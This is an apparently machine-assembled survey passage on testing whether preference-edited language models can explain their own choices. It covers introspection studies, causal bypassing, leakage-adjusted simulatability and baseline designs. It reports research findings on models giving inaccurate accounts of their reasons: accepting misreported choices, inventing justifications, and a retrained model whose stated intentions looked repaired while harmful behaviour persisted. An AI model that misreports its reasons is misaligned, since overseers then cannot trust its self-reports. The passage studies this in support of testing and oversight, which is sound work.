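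Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compared stated and actual priorities more directly. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which value mattered more in every pair drawn from a list of 16. They then ranked the same values by the models' choices in AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 scenarios. In one scenario, an AI system discovers that another AI has faked test results, and exposing it would halt trials that are helping dying patients. The two rankings correlated at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in their choices.

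With only 16 values, a rank correlation has to be about 0.5 in size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so neither figure shows that the models' priorities were the reverse of what they stated. Still, both models' stated priorities matched their actual ones poorly, and in a similar way. Models from two companies gave privacy a high priority and made the same mistake in describing it. If models describe assistants in general, their shared description can be wrong about all of them.

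The questions may also have forced the models to rank values when they had no clear preference between them. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference" when stating their values. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between stated values and choices rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. A test of an edited model should therefore separate pairs where it has a definite preference from pairs where it would rather not choose.

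AI models differ considerably in their values and choices. Chiu and colleagues found that care ranked among the top three values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When told to mark only the technique of a pupil's essay that hinted at trouble at home, Gemini and DeepSeek reported the concern, while GPT-4.1 and Claude did not. Predictions based on a general description of AI assistants would be wrong for at least one of these pairs.

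### Edits that make the general answer wrong

The best reply to this view is to edit a model so that it no longer resembles other assistants. Plunkett and colleagues did this by giving models random attribute weights. The edited models could report these weights, and a description of assistants in general can't explain that, because random weights don't follow what assistants usually prefer.

A single random edit would be weaker evidence, because the new preferences could be close to ordinary ones by chance. If there are two attributes and every direction is equally likely, the new weights have a one in four chance of lying within 45° of a typical assistant's. A description of the typical assistant would then predict at least 75% of the edited model's choices, by the geometry of the flats example. These chance effects cancel out over the 100 characters that Plunkett and colleagues used.

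An edit can also be unusual for an assistant but typical of some familiar character. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned on harmful advice may come to play a malicious assistant. It can then describe itself as such a character would, without access to its own internal states. Its description would apply to villains in general. Random weights for suction power and hose reach don't correspond to any stock character, so they are a stricter test than an edit towards malice or a taste for risk.

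Developers usually want a model to be less biased, more cautious or more honest, rather than to have random preferences. These changes bring it closer to what people expect of an assistant. Mazeika and colleagues took the targets for their citizen-assembly edit from another language model's votes, so a similar model might have guessed many of them without being trained on them.

Suppose in the flats example that a typical assistant gives quiet a weight of 2 and size a weight of 1. The base model's weights were 1 and 2, and the edit changed them to 3 and 1, which is much closer to the typical assistant. If pairs of flats are equally likely to differ in any direction, each description predicts the following share of choices:

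| Description given to the simulator | Base model's choices | Edited model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| The base model's real weights | 100% | 75% |
| The typical assistant's weights | 80% | 95% |
| The edited model's real weights | 75% | 100% |

An edited model could score about 95% by describing the typical assistant, without any information about its own weights. Testing each model's explanations against both models' choices would reveal this if the base model also described the typical assistant, because the two sets of explanations would predict the edited model's choices equally well. But if the base model described its own weights accurately and only the edited model described the typical assistant, the results would look as if the edited model had successfully reported its edit.

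Two changes to the test would help. The tester can give the simulator a description of what AI assistants in general prefer, as a control, and see whether the edited model's own explanation does better. The tester can also choose pairs on which the edited model and the typical assistant differ. If one flat leads by *q* on quiet and the other by *s* on size, these are the pairs for which

$$\frac{s}{3} < q < \frac{s}{2}$$

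Only about nine of 200 randomly chosen pairs would fall in this range, so an ordinary sample could hardly tell the two descriptions apart.

Blandfort and Pawar encountered the same problem in real models. They fine-tuned four models on records of how often each had answered "yes" to various kinds of question, then tested them on new kinds. The test asked about a tendency that varies greatly between models: how much more readily a model endorses something when endorsing it means saying "yes". All four predicted their own tendency better after the training, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from −0.17 to 0.72. Models can therefore be trained to describe themselves rather than AI assistants in general.

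The training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions fit its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85), so they partly described the model as it was before training. But Llama-3.3-70B's predictions fit its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74), even though its behaviour changed the most.

On demographic bias, the fine-tuning made three of the four models behave more like other models. Llama's self-predictions improved by 0.22 there, but predictions of Llama based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.13. More than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge could therefore have come from Llama becoming easier for anyone to predict. For Gemma-4-31B, the figures were 0.41 and 0.12, which leaves a larger part that may reflect self-knowledge. When Llama learned to predict properties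 of its next answer, almost none of its gain remained after subtracting the improvement in predictions from other models. Subtracting correlations is a rough method, and these models learned to report rates instead of new preferences. But before crediting an edited model with knowing its new preferences, a tester still has to check how much the edit improved predictions of its choices from other models' behaviour.

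## The case that correct prediction does not show the stated reason caused the choice

An edited model can describe its own weights correctly even if the description has no connection with how it chooses. Words that a model writes in one conversation can't influence a choice it makes in another, so "the stated reason caused the choice" has to mean that the preference the words describe produced both the words and the choice. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls such a report grounded, meaning that the description would change accordingly if the internal state were different.

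Suppose a researcher could switch off an edited model's preference for quiet flats without changing the rest of the model. If the model still cited quiet in its explanation, the explanation did not come from that preference. Correct predictions made while the preference was in place could not have revealed this, however many there were.

An ungrounded explanation can match a model's choices in at least three ways. The model may infer its reason from a choice already in the conversation. It may write a reason first and then make a choice that fits it. Or the edit may have taught it to pick quiet flats and, separately, to describe itself as fond of quiet.

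Recording each held-out choice in a fresh conversation keeps the model from seeing its earlier answers, which could bias the new choice. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were irrationally biased towards their own earlier answer when it was visible in the prompt. The bias almost vanished when the prompt attributed the answer to another model.

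A model can infer its reason from the choice it is explaining, even if the held-out choices are made in fresh conversations. If it has just chosen the quiet flat, it can conclude that it likes quiet, as any reader could. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this by asking for weights in conversations that contained no choices. But no arrangement of conversations can rule out that the edit itself instilled the self-description, because the edited parameters are the same in every conversation.

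### Reasons written after the choice

Psychologists study invented reasons by secretly swapping a person's choice and asking the person to justify it. People often fail to notice the swap, which is called choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this on 50 people who were comparing pairs of chatbot answers. Four times per person, Wu presented the rejected answer as the one the person had selected and asked why it was better. Participants detected 9% of the swaps. One participant had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its accuracy.

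Wu then tested 15 language models on 200 pairs of answers. After a model had chosen an answer and given its reasons, Wu congratulated it on preferring the other answer and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Models accepted it more often when their original preference was weak. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 dismissed one answer as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised the same answer as focused and clear after being told it had preferred it.

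The nine models that objected could have reread their earlier reply, which was still in the conversation. Wu repeated the test with the first reply cut to a bare label. DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the swap rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it. Six models objected almost every time with or without their earlier reasons. Wu concludes that some models detect the swap by matching text rather than monitoring themselves.

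Models may sometimes accept a misreported choice out of politeness. The label was still visible, so a model could notice the error by reading one letter. In another condition, Wu named the model's choice correctly but pressed it to change its mind, and the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. Whether they miss the error or go along with it, models can write specific, fluent reasons for choices they did not make.

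Models sometimes explain a choice when there was no earlier reason to report. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so each model's internal state was too, and it could not hold a different secret choice in each run. When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. Once one of those answers was in the conversation, their later answers agreed with it about 99% of the time, and their explanations justified whichever option had come up. In a control, the prompt supplied a secret choice and a reason for it (the option was even-numbered), and the models reported that reason, which shows they could report an earlier reason when there was one.

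Unlike a secret number, a preference for quiet flats is present in the model's parameters before anyone asks about it, but individual choices still depend partly on chance. The edited model with weights of 3 for quiet and 1 for size takes the large flat about 12% of the time in the simplest comparison. If it explains that choice by claiming that space matters more to it than quiet, a simulator will mispredict the pairs that test this trade-off. Roughly one explanation in eight could mislead in this way, even though the preference never changed. A tester can reduce the problem by asking for reasons only when the model has made its usual choice.

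### Reasons written before the choice

When a model writes its reason before it answers, the reason can directly cause the choice, but the model might have chosen differently without writing anything. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had three models answer a survey about affordable housing in the role of residents. Each model answered matched questions in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by a choice. Depending on the model, choices made after an explanation differed from choices made alone in 20.6% to 35.3% of comparisons. Randomness in how the models picked their words would cause some differences anyway, but choices made before an explanation mostly matched those made alone, which suggests that writing the reason first changed some of the choices.

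*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) changed the agent's reasoning text directly. Inserting a neutral sentence altered the agent's preferred action in only 9.6% of cases. Inserting a sentence that supported the action it already favoured raised the average probability of that action from 0.757 to 0.989. The text had less influence when the agent's preference was already strong. A model's own reasons can therefore most easily influence weak preferences, which a mild edit is likely to produce.

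How much this matters depends on how people will use the edited model. If it will always reason before choosing, the written reasons are part of how it decides, and a test should include them. If it will answer directly, a match between its reasons and the choices it makes after writing them may show only that it follows its own text.

### Descriptions learned alongside the preference

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, gave a name to the possibility that an edit instils a preference and a description of it separately. In the usual experiment, researchers change a model's internal state and check whether its report changes to match. They hope for this causal structure:

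$$\text{edit} \rightarrow \text{preference} \rightarrow \text{choices and report}$$

Causal bypassing produces the same accurate reports through two separate paths:

$$\text{edit} \rightarrow \text{preference} \rightarrow \text{choices} \qquad\qquad \text{edit} \rightarrow \text{report}$$

In Morris and Plunkett's example, fine-tuning makes a model seek risks and also gives it the stored belief "I am risk-seeking". If the taste for risk disappeared but the belief remained, the model would still report that it was risk-seeking.

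*Can LLMs Introspect?* applies a similar objection to the study with random weights. Fine-tuning may have updated the model's stored information about Macbeth, as it might for a city. When asked for Macbeth's weights, the model could retrieve that information without examining any decision. Plunkett and colleagues had acknowledged this possibility.

A retrieved report can still be grounded. A single stored fact, such as "Macbeth wants low ceilings", could guide both the choices and the report, so erasing it would change both. Causal bypassing requires the model to store the preference twice, in one form that guides its choices and another that it can state.

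*Can LLMs Introspect?* requires more than a shared cause, because it challenges the claim that models monitor their own processing. It describes a hypothetical rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal signal exceeds some threshold. The printed sentence would be reliable and would depend on the signal, but the rule would not represent the model's state as a state. This higher standard matters little for predicting choices.

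### Changing the state and changing the words

A grounded report should change when the internal state it describes changes, and stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes. Researchers have tested both, though on simpler reports than explanations of preferences.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report their own internal signals, such as how active a particular neuron was while the model read a certain word. After ordinary fine-tuning on correct readings, the models' reports were accurate on new text. The researchers then set the neuron to different values while the model was reading, which nobody can do with a preference. Reports of some early-layer signals followed the new values well, with a correlation of up to 0.86. Reports of later-layer signals were no better than chance,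 except near the end of the text. The models had apparently learned to estimate the neuron's usual value from other information correlated with it.

When the training also included replaced values, the reports followed the neuron and stayed accurate on unaltered text. The improvement over ordinary training was largest on unfamiliar material such as Bengali.

These results show that an ungrounded report can still be accurate on new examples, so predicting held-out choices correctly does not prove that a report is grounded. They don't show that this happens with edited preferences. Much of a neuron's activity can be estimated from the text, but a description of two condominiums reveals nothing about Macbeth's random weights. To report those weights without grounding, a model would need a separately stored description of them, and Tang and colleagues' experiment does not show how readily a preference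 edit creates one.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* intervened more directly by adding a concept's pattern to a model's internal activity and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. Morris and Plunkett considered this the only experiment that effectively ruled out bypassing, because a pattern for, say, capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of being injected. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* added trials in which the prompt merely told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections too, so they may only have detected something unusual. A test of preferences would need to show that the model can name its new preference after the intervention, not just report a disturbance.

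The opposite test holds the situation fixed and changes the words around it. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 a data-entry task that rejected every submission. With each action, the model rated its own strain from 1 to 7. It could also use a tool that was described as clearing the model's internal state and returning it to a baseline, but the tool did nothing to the task. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. A neutral status check had less effect in every model, and none in Claude Opus 4.5. With the soothing description, the drop was just as large when the tool's reply was not soothing. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even after they were told to ignore such language.

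The tool's description went beyond paraphrase by making a claim about the model's own state. A lower rating could be a reasonable inference from a false claim, or the description could have changed some real internal state, as Szeider allows. Ratings of strain are also not reasons for a choice.

A closer test for the flats would present the same decibel figures under two labels, "noise level" and "peace and quiet", and collect the model's choices and explanations for each. If the model's stated weight for quiet rose under the second label while its choices stayed the same, the explanation would depend on something that doesn't affect the choices. If both shifted together, the label would have changed the preference, and the explanation could still be based on that preference.

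### A model that chose well before it could report

Atkinson and colleagues looked inside edited models for evidence that choices and reports share a cause. They repeated the random-weight edit on Qwen3 models of several sizes, but trained only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and kept the original parameters fixed. Everything the edit taught the model is therefore in the adapter. They trained the models only on choices, not on reports, and saved copies (checkpoints) during training.

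Two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model differed sharply. The last two columns below apply the earlier formula to the correlations, treating them as cosines.

| Qwen3-32B | Choices and target weights | Reports and choices | Choices predicted from the target | Choices predicted from the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 81% | 58% |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 87% | 81% |

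At checkpoint 1000, the model's choices already followed the target weights closely, but the model lacked the ability to report them. A simulator that relied on its report would have done little better than guessing, and a developer might have wrongly concluded that the edit had failed or that the model had no stable preferences. More training on choices alone largely supplied the missing ability. A failed prediction can therefore reflect poor reporting of a preference that the model did learn.

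The smaller models (4 and 8 billion parameters) also learned to choose well, with correlations near 0.9, but their reports were negatively correlated with their choices. Someone who believed the reports would have predicted worse than chance. The reports still contained information, since reversing them would have improved a simulator's predictions, but an ordinary test would show only that they were misleading.

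Gemma 4, a model family from Google, did not show the same delay. Its reports either improved along with its choices or stayed poor throughout. Accurate reports appeared only in the 31-billion-parameter model, and only in some training runs. Two edits can therefore produce equally good choices but very different reports, even in the same model.

The poor reports at checkpoint 1000 also depended on how the model answered. When Qwen3-32B reasoned first, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. It may have imagined a few choices while reasoning and inferred the weights from them. Or, since it also reasoned before choosing, it may have written down some weights and then followed them. This was a single run, and it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

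### Where choices and reports meet

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and Atkinson and colleagues suspected that a preference's position among the layers determined whether the model could report it. They removed the adapter a few layers at a time, from either end, and tracked when the learned preferences disappeared. The checkpoint that reported its preferences accurately responded to the removal five or six layers earlier than the one that reported them poorly. The preference seemed to have moved to earlier layers during training, where the model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words could perhaps use it.

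The researchers tested this idea by restricting which layers the edit could change. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and it could not report its preferences accurately when the edit could change all of them. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate, and it still chose well. When only the later layers were trained, the reports were always either unrelated to the choices or reversed, so the smaller number of trainable parameters can't explain the improvement. This is the study's most convincing result, because changing the preference's location changed the reports. The researchers speculate that the later layers may hold a separate version of the preference that leads to false reports, and that the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models have only this version.

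The researchers next tested whether the same parameters produce both choices and reports. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character, with one adapter on top of checkpoint 1000 and the other on top of checkpoint 3000. All 64 adapters produced good choices, but only those on checkpoint 3000 produced accurate reports. For each adapter, the researchers raised its strength gradually from zero and estimated how much each component contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its reports. They calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions, where 1 means that the same components matter in the same proportions.

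This attribution similarity averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, a difference with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.36. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. As a check, the researchers kept only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the effect.

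These results count against the idea that every accurate report comes from a separately stored description. In this setting, accurate reports seem to draw on much the same parameters as the choices do. The model may still be retrieving information to produce these reports, but that information would also guide its choices.

The evidence is weaker for any individual model. The two groups' scores overlapped, and Atkinson and colleagues warn that a low score is not strong evidence that a report is unfaithful. They suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are accurate but ungrounded. Every faithful adapter was also built on the longer-trained checkpoint, and longer training might raise the similarity for reasons unrelated to accurate reporting. A comparison of 100 characters within checkpoint 1000 avoids this confound, but it found a correlation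 between similarity and faithfulness of only 0.20, with an interval that barely excluded zero.

Shared parameters also don't prove that the report would change if the preference were set to a new value. A direct test would change Macbeth's preference about ceilings inside the model without further training, as Tang and colleagues did with neurons, and check whether both the choices and the report change to match.

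### When the cause does not matter

An explanation that reliably predicts an edited model's choices is useful to a developer even if the stated reason didn't cause them. For choices like those in the test, made by the same version of the model under the same conditions, the simulator's score already measures everything the developer needs. If the model is changed, the explanation may no longer predict its choices.

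The reply fails for new kinds of choice. Morris and Plunkett argue that training can't supply stored self-knowledge for every context, whereas a model that could inspect the preference itself might describe it correctly in an unfamiliar context. A model that has stored "I like quiet flats" may have nothing stored about whether it would recommend a quiet office over a well-equipped one, even if the edit changed that preference too. Tang and colleagues' results with unfamiliar text also suggest this. A tester who draws every held-out pair from the range of flats used in the edit would miss this problem.

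Predicting choices from the model's explanation can also fail when someone changes the model again. Further fine-tuning, or a vector that shifts the model's choices while it runs, could alter the preference but leave the model's stored description of it unchanged. The explanation would then predict the choices the model would have made before the change, so the test has to be repeated after each change.

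The risk is greatest when a developer uses the explanations to check whether a repair has worked. Training may stop a model from describing an unwanted preference without removing the preference. Vaugrante and colleagues saw something close to this when they retrained their harmful trivia models on correct answers. When asked what they would prefer to do, the models chose the harmful option 92% of the time before the retraining and 9% afterwards, but their measured harmfulness fell by less than half. The strict scoring may exaggerate this gap, but a developer who relied on the stated intentions would have thought the repair almost complete.

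## What can be predicted without the explanation

The four views disagree first about how much an explanation adds to what a simulator could learn elsewhere. If an edited model can report its new preferences, its explanation should improve predictions even for a simulator that has already seen some of its choices. If models only describe AI assistants in general, a description by anyone who knows assistants should help just as much. This holds whether or not the stated reason caused the choices.

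### Explanations that name the answer

An explanation can help a simulator by naming the options a model prefers instead of its reasons for preferring them. For example, the edited model's explanation might list Elm Court, Harbour House and the Old Mill as flats it likes. If these flats appear again in the held-out pairs, a simulator can pick them by name without learning that the model likes them because they are quiet. Researchers call this leakage. A complete ranking of 20 flats would predict the choice in all 190 pairs of those flats, but it would not help predict a choice between two new ones.

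*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early adjustment for leakage. The simulator had to predict the same answer that was being explained, so leakage was common. Even human-written explanations gave the answer away about 85% of the time on commonsense questions and about 97% on questions about how two sentences relate.

To detect leakage, the researchers hid the question and showed the simulator only the explanation. If it still predicted the answer, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then calculated the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averaged the two results. For item *i*, let *aᵢ* be 1 if the simulator is right with the explanation and 0 if it is wrong, let *bᵢ* be the same without the explanation, and let *kᵢ* be 1 if the explanation leaks. With *n₁* leaking items and *n₀* others, leakage-adjusted simulatability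 (LAS) is

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,k_i=0}(a_i - b_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,k_i=1}(a_i - b_i)\right]$$

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the commonsense questions, the simulator was 92.3% accurate with one model's explanations, slightly above the 90.1% with human explanations. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 and the human ones 14.7. Crowd workers who rated the explanations did not correct for leakage, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

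For the flats, a tester could show the simulator the explanation and the names of the two flats, but hide their features. In this invented example, the simulator can pick the right flat from the names alone in 150 of 200 pairs:

| | Correct without the explanation | Correct with it | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names are enough (150 pairs) | 105 (70%) | 144 (96%) | 26 |
| Names are not enough (50 pairs) | 35 (70%) | 30 (60%) | −10 |
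| All pairs (200) | 140 (70%) | 174 (87%) | 17 |

The ordinary gain is 17 points, but LAS is only (26 − 10) / 2 = 8. The explanation helped because it named flats, and it made the predictions worse where the names were no use.

The adjustment works less well when there are only two options. A simulator that learns nothing from the explanation still guesses right half the time, so many pairs end up in the leaking group by chance. The pairs on which the explanation pointed to the wrong flat then fall into the other group and lower its score. It is simpler to build the held-out pairs from flats that appear in neither the explanation nor the edit. The citizen-assembly test would not have met this requirement, because its new questions reused outcomes from training.

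Using new questions doesn't always prevent leakage. In one example from Hong and Roth, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. In its reasoning about a different question on the same passage, the model had already noted that the passage did not mention this office. The simulator had predicted a founding date, but after reading that reasoning it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The explanation contained the answer, so the simulator didn't need a general rule about how the model reads.

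Hiding the names can also fail. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how small classifiers would label texts, such as whether a biography described a dentist or a surgeon. The researchers replaced the labels with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on to make the language models rely on the explanations. They then added a fake explanation that only revealed which profession each number stood for. It outscored all the real explanations of the same type, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Similarly, if a tester renames the flats "Flat 1" and "Flat 2", an explanation that praises "the converted chapel by the canal" will reveal what the new name was meant to hide.

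### Predictions from general knowledge

Poché and colleagues' simulators hardly needed explanations when the labels were visible. By design, the classifier was wrong on half the test items, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators that had seen neither explanations nor any of the classifier's decisions scored above 70%. They must have matched at least two fifths of the classifier's errors, presumably because texts that mislead a classifier also mislead a language model.

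Explanations of very different quality then produced the same score. For the label "dentist", one method listed words like "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against it, while another listed "dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it. Simulators averaged 71.2% with either method's explanations on a set of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Telling them explicitly to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

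Poché and colleagues note that these results do not prove that the simulators ignored the explanations. Three of their four simulators improved slightly with them, most clearly on emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. They recommend including more of the items that the classifier got wrong, because its behaviour on those items differs from what anyone would expect. After a preference edit, the corresponding items are the pairs on which the edit changed the model's choice.

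### Predictions from observed choices

A simulator can also learn from the edited model's other choices. This is a stricter baseline than general knowledge, because those choices already reflect the edit.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the priorities that models had been instructed to follow with priorities fitted to their actual choices. The fitted priorities predicted held-out choices better, and a smaller advantage remained when both methods allowed for imperfect decision-making. An edited model's past choices are therefore a better guide to its new ones than the purpose of the edit is.

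Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, directly compared people's choices with their stated reasons. The 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. They could look at their choices while writing, and the agent's choices could determine their bonus. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted each person's choices on 13 new pairs.

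| What Claude was given | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory. Two easy choices, where one lottery was clearly better, gave only 68%. Among people for whom one method was more accurate, 56% picked that method, which is not reliably better than chance.

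The percentages don't carry over to language models, which may describe themselves better or worse than people do. Ellis and Huang think the instructions were weak because they were poorly written. Claude's descriptions did about as well as the choices, so words can convey the information, but they averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants'. Language models can easily write at length, but GPT-4o's reports of its random attribute weights often got the direction of a preference wrong.

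The same comparison applies to the random-weight edit, and geometry gives a rough estimate of the result. If a simulator is given one choice between two options that differ at random on five attributes, its best guess is that the model's weights point in the same direction as the difference between the chosen and the rejected option. The angle between that guess and the true weights averages 7/6 of a radian, or about 67°, so the simulator is wrong on 67 out of every 180 new pairs and predicts the other 63% correctly. Given two choices, it predicts about 68% correctly, the same as the estimate for GPT-4o's five reported weights.

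This calculation assumes that the model follows its weights consistently and that every direction is equally likely. The report still has some value, because a simulator could combine it with the choices and probably do better than with either alone. But a gain of 18 points over guessing seems much less impressive when two observed choices can match it.

Simulators also differ in how they combine the two sources. Ellis and Huang found that when a person's instructions and choices led to different predictions, Claude, given both, followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. A simulator that gives more weight to words than to behaviour could do worse with an inaccurate self-explanation than with the choices alone.

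### Preferences that do not affect effort

A model's observed choices predict its further choices of the same kind very well. The utilities that Zhou and Ackerman fitted averaged 94.4% accuracy on held-out choices and never fell below 88.9% for any combination of model and outcome type. Some of these choices may have been easy to predict, since many outcomes combined a group with a number of lives saved, and most people would rather save 1,000 lives than ten. Even so, few explanations could improve much on 94% accuracy.

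The same utilities did not predict how well the models wrote in the sponsored competition. Across 8,400 pairs of entries, the preferred outcome made no reliable difference to quality for any model on any of the four writing tasks. This was also true when the gaps in utility were larger and when the models were allowed to reason before writing essays.

Other changes to the prompt could improve the models' writing. Telling the models to try hard improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and made essays about 17 words longer, while a preferred outcome made them 0.3 words longer. When the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", its work won 61.2% of comparisons. When a win would fund something harmful, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons against a version with no stated cause. The judges could therefore detect differences in quality, and the stated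 consequences of winning could affect the writing, but the models' own rankings of those consequences did not affect it.

The fitted preferences were probably not weak only because the choices were hypothetical. Wang and colleagues made models carry out the tasks they chose and still found stable preferences, which were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. Preferences may also affect some other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

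A model's explanation can lead readers to expect more than its choices would. If a model says that it cares deeply about pandas, a reader will expect it to try harder when a panda's life depends on the result, which a list of its choices wouldn't suggest. The statement could predict the model's choices between animals very well and still mislead the reader about its effort. A tester who wants to use explanations to predict other behaviour, such as how carefully an edited model inspects a noisy flat, has to measure that behaviour separately.

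### Descriptions written from outside

An outsider can also describe a model's preferences in words. If that description predicts the model's choices as well as the model's own description does, then producing a useful description doesn't require the model's self-knowledge.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a model to explain reward models, which score chatbot answers during training but output only a number, with no explanation. The explainer received two answers, marked to show which had scored higher, and proposed reasons such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". To train it, the researchers added the feature to the losing answer and removed it from the winning one, then rewarded the explainer for reasons that changed both scores in the expected direction.

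A judge that read one of these reasons could pick the winning answer 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the models involved. But the judge saw the same two answers the reason was written for. If only the winner has bullet points, a reason that mentions bullet points identifies it, even if the reward model scores only accuracy. This is the leakage problem from 2020 again, so the percentages are weak evidence that the reasons would predict the winner in new pairs.

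The editing test is more informative, and its results were lower. Both edits had the expected effect for 38% to 48% of the reasons. If each edit independently raised or lowered the score at random, both would have the expected effect 25% of the time. GPT-4o scored 35% to 38% without special training. He and colleagues also used the reasons to build training data that discouraged reward models from favouring superficial features. This raised one reward model's score on a test of such errors from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after the same amount of ordinary extra training.

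The "weights to words" method of Wojtowicz and colleagues tests descriptions on new choices, but those choices are made by people. A language model suggested reasons for preferring one option to another and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films or privacy for moral dilemmas. The researchers then estimated each participant's preferences on those dimensions from 20 choices. These estimates predicted held-out choices better than ten random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Ten unnamed dimensions chosen to capture as much variation between the options as possible did no better than the named ones, so putting the preferences into words did not reduce accuracy.

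The method also measures how much information people can add beyond their choices. Some participants saw the inferences drawn from each choice and could remove any they disagreed with. Their corrections raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points on dilemmas but did not improve it for films, although participants clearly preferred the corrected film profiles. Corrections helped most after only a few choices and less as choices accumulated.

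A tester could fit a profile to an edited model's choices, put the profile into words and ask the model to correct it. If the corrections improved predictions, the model would have contributed something that those choices did not show. Repeating this with 5, 10 and 20 observed choices would measure how quickly that contribution disappears as the tester sees more choices.

In one study, written descriptions of values were much worse than examples at predicting how training a model on one value affects others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how closely the resulting models followed each of 66 values. They wanted to predict side effects in advance, such as whether training a model to be considerate would also make it more honest. Similarity between the written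 descriptions of two values barely predicted these effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods compared the model's internal activity on examples of the two values in action and reached 0.45, about half the highest score that any similarity measure could achieve.

This is evidence that behaviour predicts the effects of a preference edit better than the name of the intended preference does. It is weaker evidence against self-explanations, because the descriptions were definitions of values, not reasons that a trained model gave, and a program only compared their wording and did not reason from them about particular choices. A simulator might predict choices better from the same sentences.

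Researchers who can inspect a model's internal activity may be able to predict its choices without its explanations. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. Outside testers who use a model through a company's service usually can't inspect that activity, so self-explanations are potentially more useful to them than to the developer who made the edit.

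### The comparisons a test needs

A test of an edited model needs at least four comparison conditions besides the one with its self-explanation. Every condition should give the simulator the same small set of the edited model's choices and use held-out pairs that contain only new flats. Otherwise, the explanation could improve predictions simply by naming flats or revealing choices that the other conditions left out.

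| What the simulator reads besides the choices | What it rules out if the self-explanation predicts better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The choices and general knowledge were enough |
| The base model's explanation | The model's old reasons would have done as well |
| A description of what AI assistants usually prefer | Any assistant's description would have done as well |
| An outside model's description, written from the same choices | An observer could have worked out the same reasons |

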